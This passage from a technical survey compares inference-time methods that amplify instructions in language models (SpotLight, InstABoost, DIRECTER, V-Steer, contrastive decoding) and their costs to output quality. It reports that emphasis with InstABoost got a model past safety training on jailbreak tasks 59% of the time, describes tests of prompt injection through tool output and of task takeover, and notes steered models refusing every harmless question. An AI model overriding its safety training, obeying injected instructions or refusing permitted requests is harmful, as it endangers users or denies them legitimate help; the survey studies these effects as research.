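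If the two groups are equally large and *e^B* is 10, the rest of the text drops from 50% of the weight to 9%. That text includes the user's question. Guardieiro and colleagues show that the model can still use details from it if their weight stays above a certain level, but may lose them if it falls below that level.

Guardieiro and colleagues criticize SpotLight for forcing every head towards the same target. They recommend a fixed boost instead, which is their own method, InstABoost. Suppose a head gives the instruction only 0.1% of its attention because it has some other function. A fixed tenfold boost would raise this to 1%, but SpotLight with a 10% target would raise it to 9%.

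Oversteering can also make models refuse harmless requests. Venkateswaran and Contractor gave models a system prompt telling them to refuse harmful requests and answer all others. With PASTA emphasizing that prompt, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B refused every harmless question. Raising SpotLight's target made models refuse more harmful requests but also answer fewer harmless ones.

Applying the same strength at every token may be wrong in principle, because it doesn't imitate what a successful prompt does. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) compared a model's internal activity on the same answers with and without a prompt asking for a certain behavior, such as sycophancy. The prompt had a strong effect at some tokens and almost none at others.

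### DIRECTER: scaling the keys, then backing off

*Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes DIRECTER, which multiplies the cached keys of the instruction's tokens, and therefore their attention scores, by 100. A score of 0.5 becomes 50, which gives that token nearly all of the head's attention, while a score of −0.5 becomes −50, which gives the token almost none. Whether the multiplier is applied therefore matters more than its exact size, and accuracy hardly changed when Kang and Kim varied it from 10 to 100,000.

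To control the strength, they change the number of layers in which the keys are scaled. Before writing the answer, the program scales the keys in one layer at a time and measures how much this disturbs the whole network. For layer ℓ, the score is proportional to

$$\sum_{j} \Big[ \text{dist}\big(H^{(j)}_{\text{in}},\, H^{(j,\ell)}_{\text{out}}\big) + \text{dist}\big(H^{(j,\ell)}_{\text{in}},\, H^{(j)}_{\text{out}}\big) \Big]$$

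*H*_in and *H*_out are the input and output of the attention step in layer *j*, and the superscript ℓ marks values from the run with layer ℓ steered. The function dist is the cosine distance, which measures how much two lists of numbers differ in direction. The first term measures changes to a layer's output, and the second measures changes that reach its input from earlier layers.

With the layers ranked, the program goes through these steps for every new token:

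1. Run the model normally and note the two most probable tokens.
2. If the second has less than half the probability of the first, choose the first and move on.
3. Otherwise, run the model again with the keys scaled in all 32 layers.
4. Accept the top token from that run if its *ordinary* probability is at least half that of the ordinary top token.
5. If it isn't, drop the less sensitive half of the layers and try again, with 16 layers, then 8, 4, 2 and 1.
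6. If the last attempt also fails, use the ordinary top token.

A difficult token can therefore take seven runs, while an easy one takes one.

### The plausibility threshold

The test in step 4 is a plausibility threshold. If *p* is the model's ordinary distribution and *v* is the token that steering proposes, the program accepts *v* when

$$p(v) \;\ge\; \beta \,\max_u p(u)$$

Kang and Kim set β to 0.5. The rule comes from contrastive decoding, where Li, Holtzman and colleagues used 0.1 to exclude improbable tokens such as "NetMessage" before comparing a large model with a small one.

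The threshold also protected obvious choices. In one of the paper's examples, the models split the word "unicorn" into "unic" and "orn". After "unic", both models gave "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so the difference between them was almost zero, smaller than for many bad continuations. With a top probability of 0.99, any other token needs a probability of at least 0.099 to pass the threshold. The others share only 0.01, so "orn" is the only candidate left. Because the threshold is relative to the top token's probability, it is stricter when the model is more confident.

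Suppose the three most likely tokens have ordinary probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.03. With β = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30. If scaling the keys in all 32 layers puts the third token on top, DIRECTER rejects it because 0.03 is below the threshold. If scaling them in only 16 layers puts the second token on top, DIRECTER accepts it because 0.35 is above the threshold.

If the second token's probability had been 0.25, only the first token could have passed the test. Steering could then only have confirmed the first token or failed the test, so step 2 skips the steered run in such cases. This always happens when the top token's probability is above two thirds, because the other tokens then share less than one third.

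The threshold also limits DIRECTER to overturning logit leads smaller than 0.69, which corresponds to a probability ratio of one half. In the earlier example about the sea, "Deep" has 61% of the probability of the forbidden "The" and could replace it. A model playing a weak student could not give a wrong digit if the right one led by 3 logits, because the wrong digit would have only 5% of the right one's probability. DIRECTER is therefore suited to constraints that the model already nearly follows, but poorly suited to roles that conflict with its training.

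Another limit, according to *The Safety Operator* (2026), is that SpotLight and DIRECTER can hold back amplification but can't reduce an instruction's effect below its normal level. Doing so would be useful when a safety rule makes a model refuse harmless questions.

Contrastive decoding applies its threshold to every candidate token, whereas DIRECTER checks only the steered run's top token and, if it passes, accepts that run's whole distribution. This makes no difference under greedy decoding, which Kang and Kim used throughout, but sampling could still pick an implausible token.

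Kang and Kim also tried two tests that compare the whole steered distribution with the ordinary one. On a fifth of IFEval, the best version of each scored 74.8% and 74.3%, compared with 78.2% for the probability ratio and 72.6% without steering. They suggest that small changes spread over thousands of unlikely tokens can add up and cause a good choice to be rejected.

### Format and correct answers together

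The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The IFEval column below averages the prompt-level and instruction-level scores. In the arithmetic test, the model had to solve GSM8K problems and return the solution and answer in a given JSON format. All figures are percentages:

| Method | IFEval | Arithmetic: valid format | Arithmetic: correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 77.5 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
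| Asterisks around the instruction | 78.7 | 83.1 | 82.9 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 78.5 | 98.9 | 87.1 |
| PASTA, default setting | 71.1 | 99.2 | 48.1 |
| PASTA, tuned | 80.0 | 98.9 | 62.7 |
| SpotLight, 30% target | 65.5 | 98.8 | 38.0 |
| SpotLight, 10% target | 80.0 | 95.4 | 78.7 |
| DIRECTER | 81.8 | 99.1 | 86.9 |

PASTA clearly oversteered at its default setting: nearly every answer had the right format, but fewer than half were correct. DIRECTER almost matched its format score and raised the share of correct answers. Worked examples in the prompt did equally well, so on this task a developer could get the same benefit without changing decoding.

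Worked examples were less useful on LIFBench, a test of following instructions about long lists and documents. They lowered Llama's average score from 57.6% to 51.8%, while DIRECTER raised it to 62.0%. Most of DIRECTER's gain came from tasks with several documents.

On IFEval, the gain over no steering barely passes the unpaired test applied earlier to IntentCoding, but the lead over the tuned versions of PASTA and SpotLight is too small to pass it.

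The comparison also puts PASTA and SpotLight at a disadvantage. Kang and Kim chose PASTA's heads with 10 or 11 examples per benchmark, whereas its inventors used 1,000 per task. Kang and Kim also describe 30% as SpotLight's recommended target, but Venkateswaran and Contractor report using 10% for all models and tasks. The fairer comparison is therefore the row with the 10% target, where the loss of correct answers is 4 points instead of 45.

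Kang and Kim give an example of oversteering. The prompt contained a request for a blog post about public transportation and an instruction to begin by repeating that request word for word. With PASTA, the model instead repeated the sentence containing the instruction and wrote no post. When Kang and Kim added their plausibility check to PASTA, the model repeated the request and then wrote the post.

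They also had GPT-4o-mini judge the IFEval answers for writing quality, from 1 to 5, and for whether they completed the task, ignoring the formatting rules. Ten people then rated answers to 50 of the prompts without knowing which method had produced them:

| Method | Quality, GPT-4o-mini | Task completed, GPT-4o-mini | Quality, people | Task completed, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.39 | 84.8% | 4.36 | 84.0% |
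| PASTA | 4.24 | 81.1% | 4.17 | 81.5% |
| DIRECTER | 4.40 | 91.7% | 4.36 | 85.9% |

Both sets of ratings suggest that DIRECTER doesn't harm the writing. The ratings differ more on whether it helps the model complete its task. The gain was 6.9 points in GPT-4o-mini's ratings but only 1.9 points, or about one prompt in 50, in the human ratings.

### Steering the wrong tokens also helps

Kang and Kim ran a control in which they scaled the keys of randomly chosen prompt tokens instead of the instruction's tokens. IFEval accuracy was 77.5% without steering, 79.2% (± 1.1 points) with random tokens, and 81.8% with the instruction's tokens. Scaling random tokens therefore produced about 40% of the improvement.

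They see this as a sign that the method is safe even when someone marks the wrong words. But it also leaves unclear what the method is amplifying. Random picks may often have landed on instruction tokens, since the constraints make up much of a typical IFEval prompt. The extra 1.7 points could also be partly due to chance.

A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Kang and Kim took the instruction to refuse risky requests, which DIRECTER had emphasized in their safety tests, and put it in front of a fifth of the IFEval prompts, where it was irrelevant. Accuracy on these prompts rose from 69.1% without steering to 72.9% with it. They conclude that the threshold suppresses unnecessary steering, but that would leave the score unchanged. Emphasizing any part of the prompt may help by drawing attention away from what the model has already written. With only about 108 prompts, though,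 the increase could easily be due to chance.

The choice of layers mattered too. Ranking them at random gave 80.2%, and dropping the most sensitive layers first gave 79.0%. Versions that steered a fixed number of layers did slightly better than ordinary decoding with one or two layers, and much worse as the number grew.

### Rewritten prompts and other models

Attention methods require someone to specify which tokens to strengthen, but IFEval prompts often mix the task with the constraints. Venkateswaran and Contractor therefore used Mixtral, an open model, to rewrite the prompts so that the two are separate, and Kang and Kim used GPT-4o-mini. For example, one prompt was a request for a travel plan for Japan in a Shakespearean style without commas. In the rewritten prompt, the task is a single sentence and the ban on commas is in a list below it. Kang and Kim also gave GPT-4o-mini the benchmark's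 labels for the constraints in each prompt, which real requests don't come with.

Without steering, rewriting the prompts lowered Llama's score slightly, from 78.3% to 77.5%. DIRECTER's gain is therefore 3.5 points over the original prompts, rather than the 4.3 points measured over the rewritten ones. In a more realistic test, Llama had to find the instruction in the original prompt on its own before DIRECTER strengthened attention to it. This scored 80.1%, a gain of 1.8 points, while putting asterisks around the instruction scored 79.2%. Llama sometimes picked the wrong words, as when a prompt asked for a letter, written in lowercase, urging a friend to vote, and it marked the request to vote instead of the rule about lowercase.

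SpotLight's low baseline is another reason to doubt the setup. Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B met every constraint in only 42% of Venkateswaran and Contractor's prompts, even under loose checking. Kang and Kim measured 73.5% for the same model, averaged over strict and loose checking. Mixtral's rewriting or some other detail may have made the prompts harder to follow, and part of SpotLight's gain may only offset that difficulty.

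DIRECTER helped other models less than Llama 3.1 8B. These are their average IFEval scores:

| Model | No steering | Worked examples | SpotLight, 10% target | DIRECTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 61.3 | 56.0 | 60.6 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 63.9 | 67.8 | 62.8 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.4 | 71.5 | 74.9 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 81.6 | 81.9 | 81.7 | 83.5 |

The gains range from 0.3 to 3.2 points, and another method did better on two of the four models. But DIRECTER never scored below ordinary decoding, even when Kang and Kim changed β to 0.3 or 0.7. Tuned PASTA, SpotLight and worked examples each lowered the score of at least one model.

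### Speed

DIRECTER produced about 16% fewer tokens per second than ordinary decoding. It avoids much of the computation of a second run by skipping steering wherever the model is confident. However, ranking the layers delays the first token, which took 1.16 seconds instead of 0.028. A user would barely notice this delay in a long answer, but it would account for most of the time for a short one.

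Editing the cache also lets the program use FlashAttention, a common way to compute attention quickly without storing the full table of weights. *PRISM-Δ* (2026) notes that PASTA has to change those weights, which makes it incompatible with FlashAttention. Li, Niu and colleagues edit keys in their own method, SEKA, for the same reason, but they amplify directions learned in advance instead of scaling the whole key.

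### V-Steer: when the system prompt and the user disagree

DIRECTER assumes that the prompt contains one set of instructions. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, July 2026) deals with prompts that contain two conflicting sets, such as a system prompt requiring English and a user asking for French. Developers generally want the system prompt to take precedence, so the paper's method, V-Steer, strengthens the system instruction and weakens the user's conflicting one.

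After processing the prompt, V-Steer takes the most probable first token of the answer and calculates how much each instruction contributed to that token's logit through each attention head. In heads where the user's instruction contributed more than the system instruction, it multiplies the cached values of the system instruction by 3.5 and those of the user's instruction by 0.25. It then generates the whole answer with the edited cache.

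Changing a value doesn't alter the attention weights, so strengthening one instruction doesn't automatically reduce the contribution of the other text in that head. The edit also happens only once. Llama 3.1 8B took 10.3 milliseconds per token without steering, 10.4 with V-Steer and 24.7 with changed attention weights.

IHEval tests conflicts between system prompts, users, earlier conversation and the output of tools such as web search. These are the scores for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent. The last column adds a sentence to the prompt explaining which instructions take priority:

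| Type of test | No conflict | Conflict | V-Steer | V-Steer and added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting rules, one turn | 80.7 | 14.5 | 77.1 | 72.6 |
| Formatting rules, several turns | 79.6 | 20.1 | 64.5 | 62.9 |
| Extracting information | 84.4 | 21.8 | 51.6 | 41.7 |
| Generating text | 72.5 | 7.1 | 35.3 | 32.4 |
| Classification | 100 | 0.1 | 34.1 | 99.2 |
| Resisting takeover of the task | 70.2 | 19.2 | 58.7 | 65.9 |
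| Keeping information secret | 68.2 | 11.3 | 19.4 | 42.4 |
| Instructions in a tool's normal output | 85.1 | 7.8 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| Instructions injected through a tool | 91.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 |
| Average | 81.3 | 11.3 | 38.3 | 47.6 |

V-Steer restores most of the model's compliance with formatting rules but does almost nothing against instructions in a tool's output. This is a serious weakness for AI agents, which read web pages and files that an attacker may have written.

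V-Steer also improved larger models, raising the average from 19.8% to 37.0% for Qwen2.5 7B, from 29.1% to 53.8% for the 14B version and from 42.8% to 63.8% for the 32B version. With the added sentence, it outscored the training method HieraCRO on three of the four models, by at most 1.7 points.

The main results assume that someone has already marked the two conflicting instructions. A simpler version strengthens the whole system message and weakens the whole user message. On ordinary questions, this weakens the question itself. Llama's score fell from 66.1% to 57.6% on MMLU and from 82.4% to 80.1% on IFEval. Weakening the user's message by 25% instead of 75% reduced the MMLU loss to 1.9 points. At that setting, compliance on a separate set of simple conflicts was 60.6%, compared with 82.9% at full strength and 6.8% without steering.

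V-Steer limits the damage by editing only the attention heads that favor the user's instruction, rather than checking each new token as DIRECTER does. Editing every head raised the share of answers that collapsed into repetition from 0.02% to 0.29%, with hardly any gain in compliance. Zeng and colleagues also found that very strong settings could raise the score for resisting takeover attempts, but the attacks failed because the model no longer wrote coherent text.

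## What amplification costs in output quality

A program that only checks constraints can give a high score to a bad answer. Li, Niu and colleagues tested Selective Prompt Anchoring on a pronoun task whose original scoring could reward an empty response, so they changed the scoring. In an example from *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which steers a model's internal activity, the system prompt required an answer beginning with "Hello", while the user asked for "Greetings". Steering made the model begin with "Hello", but the content of the answer got worse.

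### How amplification damages text

Amplification multiplies a token's probability by the ratio of its probabilities under the two prompts, raised to the power α. Decoding can therefore select an improbable nonsense token if its ratio is large enough, such as the scrap of web code in the earlier example.

Unlikely tokens can also do harm collectively when the program samples. Suppose they hold 3% of the probability under the full prompt, split equally between tokens that are ten times less likely under the reduced prompt and tokens that are ten times more likely there. At α = 1, the first group rises from 1.5% to 15% before rescaling, while the second can lose at most 1.5%. After rescaling, the unlikely tokens hold 12% of the probability. Random differences between the two runs can therefore be enough to make sampling less reliable.

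Amplification can cause errors at steps where the instruction is irrelevant. An instruction to sound cheerful shouldn't affect arithmetic, but any change to a prompt shifts the probabilities a little. Suppose the right digit has a probability of 0.50 with the instruction and 0.52 without it, and a wrong digit has 0.40 with it and 0.36 without it. At α = 1, the right digit still scores higher, 0.48 to 0.44. At α = 2, the wrong digit scores higher, 0.49 to 0.46.

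Such errors are more likely in a longer answer. If amplification spoils one token in a thousand, a 500-token answer has a 39% chance of containing at least one spoiled token.

Amplification can make one instruction crowd out another. Suppose a prompt asks for an email that stays under 50 words and ends with a phone number. At the point where the number should start, its first token has a logit 0.6 higher than the end-of-text token before amplification. The instructions raise the phone number token's logit by 1 and the end token's by 2, so amplification favors the length limit more and shrinks the lead by α. Above α = 0.6, the email ends without the number.

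Amplifying an instruction too much can also stop the model from doing the task. Guardieiro and colleagues told Llama 3 8B to express sadness and asked it how it defined art. With SpotLight's attention target at 20%, the model gave a sad answer about art. At 40%, it wrote only about its sadness. A judging model gave both answers 1 out of 2 for fluency, but relevance fell from 2 to 0.

Emphasizing an instruction can also override safety training. On Guardieiro and colleagues' jailbreak tasks, an ordinary instruction never got the model to give a harmful answer, but the same instruction with InstABoost did so 59% of the time. SpotLight and InstABoost change attention instead of logits, so their results show what too much emphasis can do, but not what value of α would have the same effect.

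Amplification makes samples less varied. Suppose three openings for a story have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under the full prompt and are equally likely under the reduced prompt. Two samples start the same way 38% of the time without amplification, 50% at α = 1 and 64% at α = 2.

Amplification can also even out the probabilities. If the full prompt gives the three openings probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and the reduced prompt gives them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, amplification at α = 1 makes them almost equally likely. *G2* (2025) uses this effect to get more varied answers, by contrasting the original prompt with specially written ones.

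No published test seems to directly measure how amplifying an ordinary instruction affects the variety of a model's answers. Guidance lowered pass@100 on code, which suggests a loss of variety, and *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes guidance for images as trading diversity for fidelity. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that contrasting a large model with a small one produces more varied output than other search methods but less varied output than nucleus sampling.

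### Breaking answers that were already right

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accept or Repair*, measured how often contrastive decoding turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters gave short answers to questions about passages. Some passages were ordinary texts, and others contradicted what the models had likely learned in training, for example by replacing the true name with another.

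Two of the methods they tested use the guidance formula. Context-aware decoding removes the passage from the reduced prompt. Instructive Decoding keeps the passage there but adds an instruction to ignore it, so the two runs differ only in their instructions. The table shows the change in score compared with ordinary sampling, in points:

| α | Context-aware, contradicting passages | Context-aware, ordinary passages | Instructive, contradicting passages | Instructive, ordinary passages |
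|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +3.7 | +0.2 | +1.5 | +0.4 |
| 0.5 | +5.9 | −0.1 | +2.7 | +0.5 |
| 1 | +7.8 | −2.1 | +4.5 | +0.8 |
| 2 | +8.0 | −7.7 | +5.8 | 0.0 |
| 4 | not tested | not tested | +4.2 | −4.3 |
| 8 | not tested | not tested | −7.7 | −15.3 |

These averages don't show how many correct answers became wrong. On ordinary passages, context-aware decoding at α = 1 turned 12.2% of the correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 2.7% for sampling the ordinary model a second time. Instructive Decoding at α = 2 made 8.7% of the correct answers wrong, but its average score didn't change because it also corrected wrong ones.

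In one example, the question was how many games in a row the University of Connecticut's women's basketball team had won. The passage mentioned the team's "two longest winning streaks" and gave the longer one as 111 games. Qwen3-8B answered 111 without contrast and "two" with context-aware decoding.

The formula does not raise the score of an answer that is equally likely with and without the passage. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.6 in both runs, while a wrong one has 0.10 with the passage and 0.02 without it. At α = 1, the right answer scores higher, 0.6 to 0.5, but at α = 2 the wrong one does, 2.5 to 0.6. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) also warns that too much contrast disrupts generation when the passage and the model's memory agree.

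Lee and colleagues' results for context-aware decoding fit this explanation. Of the correct answers that appeared in the passage, the method changed 15.1% to wrong ones when the model could also answer correctly without the passage, and 11.5% when it couldn't. Instructive Decoding showed the opposite pattern, with 7.1% and 9.1%, so the explanation doesn't hold for every reduced prompt.

The strengths chosen for the first six models also transferred poorly to other model families. At those strengths, Instructive Decoding lowered the average score over both kinds of passage from 67.9 to 56.1 on Yi-1.5-9B and from 68.6 to 64.3 on OLMo-2-13B. Lee and colleagues were testing rivals to their own method, but they tuned those rivals on separate questions.

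When the model would follow an instruction anyway, amplification has little to add and can still disrupt other choices, as with an ordinary passage. Instructive Decoding is the closest match to the methods for amplifying instructions, and it did no net harm up to α = 2. But these answers were only a few words long, and a program or an essay contains many more tokens that could go wrong. On the other hand, Lee and colleagues describe no plausibility threshold for these two methods, and one might have prevented some of the errors.

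### When the signal favors the wrong answer

In *CONCOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied contrastive decoding in models that describe images. These models sometimes mention objects that aren't there. The researchers ran four methods on LLaVA-1.5 7B with and without a plausibility threshold of 0.1. With the threshold, all four invented fewer objects in their descriptions and scored higher on yes-or-no questions. The contrast was the same either way, so part of the improvement that researchers might credit to it comes from the threshold.

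They then removed the threshold and tested the contrast by itself. For each of 2,000 photographs, the model had to pick the one object out of five that was in the picture. It answered 71.1% of the questions correctly without contrast:

| Method | What the reference run receives | Questions where the signal favored the right object | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Accuracy, α = 1 | Accuracy, α = 3 |
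|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual contrastive decoding | Image with added noise | 41.6% | 62 | 100 | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| Instruction contrastive decoding | Instruction to act as a confused object detector | 93.6% | 135 | 8 | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| Self-introspective decoding | Parts of the image that got little attention | 74.7% | 288 | 81 | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| Attentional vision calibration | Parts of the image that got most attention | 98.3% | 255 | 15 | 83.1% | 87.2% |

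Raising α from 1 to 3 helped the two methods whose signal nearly always favored the right object and hurt the other two. Self-introspective decoding did well at α = 1 despite making 81 correct answers wrong, but raising α to 3 increased the harm more than the benefit. A good average at one strength therefore does not reliably predict whether a higher strength is safe.

Instruction contrastive decoding worked much less well on another family of models, InstructBLIP. It lowered accuracy from 47.2% to 41.7% on the 7B version and from 21.8% to 12.8% on the 13B version, where its signal favored the right object in only 5.6% of questions. The method may have done worse here because the confusing instruction reached only the part of these models that processes the image, not the language model itself.

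Success on a single choice didn't guarantee a better long answer either. Attentional vision calibration had the highest accuracy in the table, but when LLaVA used it to write full descriptions, the share containing an invented object rose from 46.4% to 48.0%. Instruction contrastive decoding lowered that share to 40.2%.

The finding about the threshold should also apply to instructions, because the threshold depends only on token probabilities. Bi and colleagues' test of PromptCD on text is consistent with this. The share of questions that a signal helps is less likely to carry over, since it depends on what the reference run receives. The multiple-choice test did not cover nonsense tokens, because all five options were sensible answers. To apply the idea to instructions, a researcher could measure how often the instruction signal favors a token that is both compliant and correct over one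 that is only compliant.

### Fluency and reasoning

*Commitment Before Realization* measured fluency by perplexity, which is lower when another model, in this case GPT-2, assigns the text a higher probability. Lower perplexity usually means more natural text. On all seven kinds of task, perplexity was lowest at a guidance strength of 0.5. At a strength of 4, it was 3.6 to 11.2 times as high.

Raising the guidance strength from 0.5 to 4 didn't increase compliance. When asked to use five given words, the model succeeded 32% of the time without guidance, 65% at strength 0.5 and 60% at strength 4. These were short texts from a model that fills in masked tokens, so the best strength may differ for models that write from left to right. GPT-2 also tends to assign low perplexity to repetitive text, so a low score doesn't prove that a text is good.

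Evidence on models that reason before answering comes from related methods. *DoubtLess* (2026) shortens the reasoning of Qwen3-32B through contrastive decoding, using a much smaller model and an instruction to go straight to the answer. Most of the reasoning it removed came after the model had first reached an answer, and accuracy on seven benchmarks didn't change. *Thinking by Subtraction* (2026) uses the model's confidence to control the contrast. On competition mathematics, it raised the accuracy of Qwen models with 4 to 14 billion parameters by about 3% to 5% over ordinary sampling.

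Contrast therefore doesn't have to damage reasoning, but neither paper tests amplifying a formatting rule or a role in a reasoning model. A rule such as "use no commas" applies to the final answer, and amplifying it over thousands of reasoning tokens would create many chances for error with no benefit. Amplifying only during the final answer seems safer, though it would not help if the rule stopped influencing the model during planning.

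### What each remedy needs

A lower α needs no extra software, but a developer has to test ordinary requests as well as the ones that amplification should improve. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, α = 0.5 kept roughly three quarters of the gain that context-aware decoding made at α = 1, and it almost eliminated the average loss on ordinary passages. Dong and colleagues are too optimistic in saying that α between 0.5 and 1 doesn't compromise general abilities, given Llama's losses in the strong-student role at α = 1.

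**A plausibility threshold** adds only one number to set, because the program already has the ordinary probabilities. Mu and colleagues found that adding a threshold brought modest gains when they used guidance on system prompts. It blocks nonsense but can't prevent a swap between two plausible tokens. In the cheerful arithmetic example, the wrong digit is 80% as probable as the right one, so it would pass even DIRECTER's strict threshold.

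The same check can also control the strength of other methods. Kang and Kim added it to PASTA and weakened the steering tenfold each time a token failed, down to no steering. With SpotLight, they lowered the attention target by 0.1 each time. Both versions need extra runs of the model when a token fails the check.

**Amplifying only at selected steps** needs a reliable way to tell which steps matter. Lee and colleagues tested AdaCAD, which amplifies less where the two runs agree. It made 3.9% of correct answers wrong on ordinary passages, compared with 12.2% for context-aware decoding, but gained only 3.2 points on contradicting passages, compared with 7.8 for context-aware decoding. NWCAD, a more cautious method, made 0.9% of correct answers wrong and gained 0.3 points. In a trace on Qwen3-8B, it used the contrast for at most 0.5% of tokens.

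Selective amplification doesn't always reduce output quality so much. *CoCoA* (2025) adjusts the contrast at each step according to the model's confidence and how much the two runs disagree. It reports 80.8% accuracy on passages with altered answers, 29.2 points above greedy decoding, and better results than earlier methods on passages without a conflict.

To write a better reduced prompt, someone has to work out what the two prompts should have in common. Including the task in both prevents the program from amplifying it along with the rule. On Mu and colleagues' test of security rules, Meta's model scored 62.3% without guidance. At α = 1, it apparently scored 60.7% when the reduced prompt left out the whole system prompt and 63.3% when it left out only the rules. The idea is sensible, but the margins of error overlap, so these scores support it only weakly. A reduced prompt also needs testing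 on each model, as the InstructBLIP results show.

**Checking the answer first** requires a way to tell whether an answer is good. Lee and colleagues' method, Accept-or-Repair, keeps the answer from ordinary decoding if its words appear in the passage, and otherwise tries contrastive decoding. It gained 12.5 points on contradicting passages and 2.3 on ordinary ones, where it made only 4 of 24,639 correct answers wrong. With this check in place, the strongest contrast they tried gave the best average results.

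Selective Prompt Anchoring's retry after a failed unit test works in much the same way. A short program could check for a word limit or a banned word, but checking tone or role would probably require another model, which can also make mistakes.

Each of these remedies requires a measure of harm, but the designers of the five main methods chose very different ones:

| Method | Quality measures in the main experiments | What they left out |
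|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance | Unit tests, benchmark accuracy, and human votes on relevance to the question | Factual accuracy of the guided chatbot answers |
| Selective Prompt Anchoring | Unit tests | Readability and security of the code |
| IntentCoding | Unit tests on two benchmarks and constraint checks on the other two | Whether programs that follow the style rules also work |
| System prompt strength | Mathematics scores in the strong-student role and acceptance of legitimate questions | Writing quality of the role-played essays, and variety across samples |
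| DIRECTER | Correct answers, and ratings of writing quality and task completion by a model and by people | Variety across samples |

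## Whether the gains survive a fair comparison with sampling and beam search

Most experiments on amplification compare it with greedy decoding, or with a few settings of beam search or nucleus sampling. Amplification also takes more computation than greedy decoding. Part of its advantage could therefore come from weak baselines. A user might get the same gain by choosing a better temperature, or by generating two ordinary answers and keeping the better one.

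### How far apart the standard methods are

Shi and colleagues, in their 2024 study of Llama 2, compared fourteen decoding methods and tuned each one separately for every task. These are some of their results for the 7-billion-parameter versions, in percent:

| Model and test | Greedy | Beam search | Temperature | Nucleus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, HumanEval | 12.8 | 15.2 | 15.2 | 9.1 |
| Basic, GSM8K | 13.9 | 17.2 | 16.3 | 13.0 |
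| Chat, HumanEval | 12.8 | 14.0 | 14.6 | 13.4 |
| Chat, GSM8K | 24.8 | 28.8 | 25.5 | 24.3 |
| Chat, AlpacaEval | 76.4 | 77.9 | 77.8 | 78.0 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that deterministic methods follow instructions better than sampling, because four of them beat every form of sampling on AlpacaEval, a general test of following instructions. The score is the share of answers that a judging model rates above those of an older OpenAI model. But the best deterministic method led the best sampling method by only 1.9 points, and each score has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points because the test has 805 prompts.

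Contrastive decoding, a close relative of amplification, scored highest at 81.2%, 4.8 points above greedy decoding. This lead is less convincing than it would be from a single comparison, because the researchers tested fourteen methods and picked the best of five contrast strengths for this one.

Tuning affected the scores a good deal. When Shi and colleagues used one setting for all tasks, temperature sampling lost 11.6% of its average score on the base model and 3.9% on the chat model. Contrastive decoding lost 9.4% and 3.4%.

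The choice of decoding method mattered less in larger models and in chat-trained models. On MBPP, the standard deviation of scores across the fourteen methods was 26% of the average for the small base model, 9% for the small chat model and 4% for the 70-billion-parameter chat model. None of the fourteen methods contrasts two prompts, so amplification could behave differently.

### Temperature in newer models

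Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, found that changing the temperature between 0 and 1 had no significant effect on how well models answered multiple-choice questions. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they tested no models that reason at length before answering.

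The effect of sampling temperature seems to depend on the model. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tested six open models on engineering problems. Google's two Gemma 4 models did about equally well at every temperature from 0 to 1, while ministral-3 lost 12 percentage points over that range. OpenAI's gpt-oss with reasoning on did better at higher temperatures.

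In *XTC*, Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) found that raising the temperature of Llama 3.3 70B from 1.0 to 1.15 lowered the share of IFEval prompts with every constraint met by 8.8 points. That drop is as large as the biggest IFEval gain Dong and colleagues got from amplifying system prompts with their standard wording, so a badly chosen baseline temperature could by itself produce an apparent gain of that size. The drop may be smaller in other setups, because Weidmann and colleagues were promoting an alternative to temperature and used a compressed version of the model.

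Lowering the temperature doesn't always help models follow instructions. In *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), models developed ideas over several turns under constraints that they could still recite at the end. When pressed to be original, Gemini Flash-Lite broke the constraints in 76.3% of runs at a temperature of 1.0 and in 82.9% at 0.7. With 76 runs at each setting, that difference could be due to chance. In the two other conditions, the rate was somewhat lower at 0.7.

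Developers' recommended settings are a reasonable starting point for a baseline. According to *AIDABench* (2026), a test of data analysis, Google recommends a temperature of 1.0 and a *p* of 0.95 for Gemini 3 Pro. The recommended values for Qwen3-Max are 0.7 and 0.8, or 0.6 and 0.95 when the model reasons first. The nucleus sampling baseline in *IntentCoding* used a temperature of 0.2 and a *p* between 0.7 and 0.9, which matches none of these settings, although *IntentCoding* tested older models.

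There is little evidence on beam width in current chat models, partly because developers have largely stopped using beam search for conversation. One objection, according to Aboulalaâ, is that a fixed beam width gives similar outputs however uncertain the model is about the prompt.

*Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding* (Su, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trains a small add-on network to choose the temperature for each token, leaving the language model unchanged. The network uses the model's internal state and the number of tokens remaining, and its training rewards correct final answers. On competition mathematics with Qwen3-4B, it raised pass@1 by up to 10.2% over the best fixed setting under the same token limit. A simpler version, which chooses one setting per prompt, gained 2% to 3%. The experiments covered mathematics and programming contests, not instruction following, but they suggest that even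 a well-tuned fixed temperature isn't the strongest possible baseline.

### What a fair test needs

Min-p sampling shows how a gain can vanish under closer study. It samples only from tokens that pass a plausibility threshold. Its inventors reported better quality and more variety than nucleus sampling, and ICLR 2025, a leading conference, selected their paper for an oral presentation.

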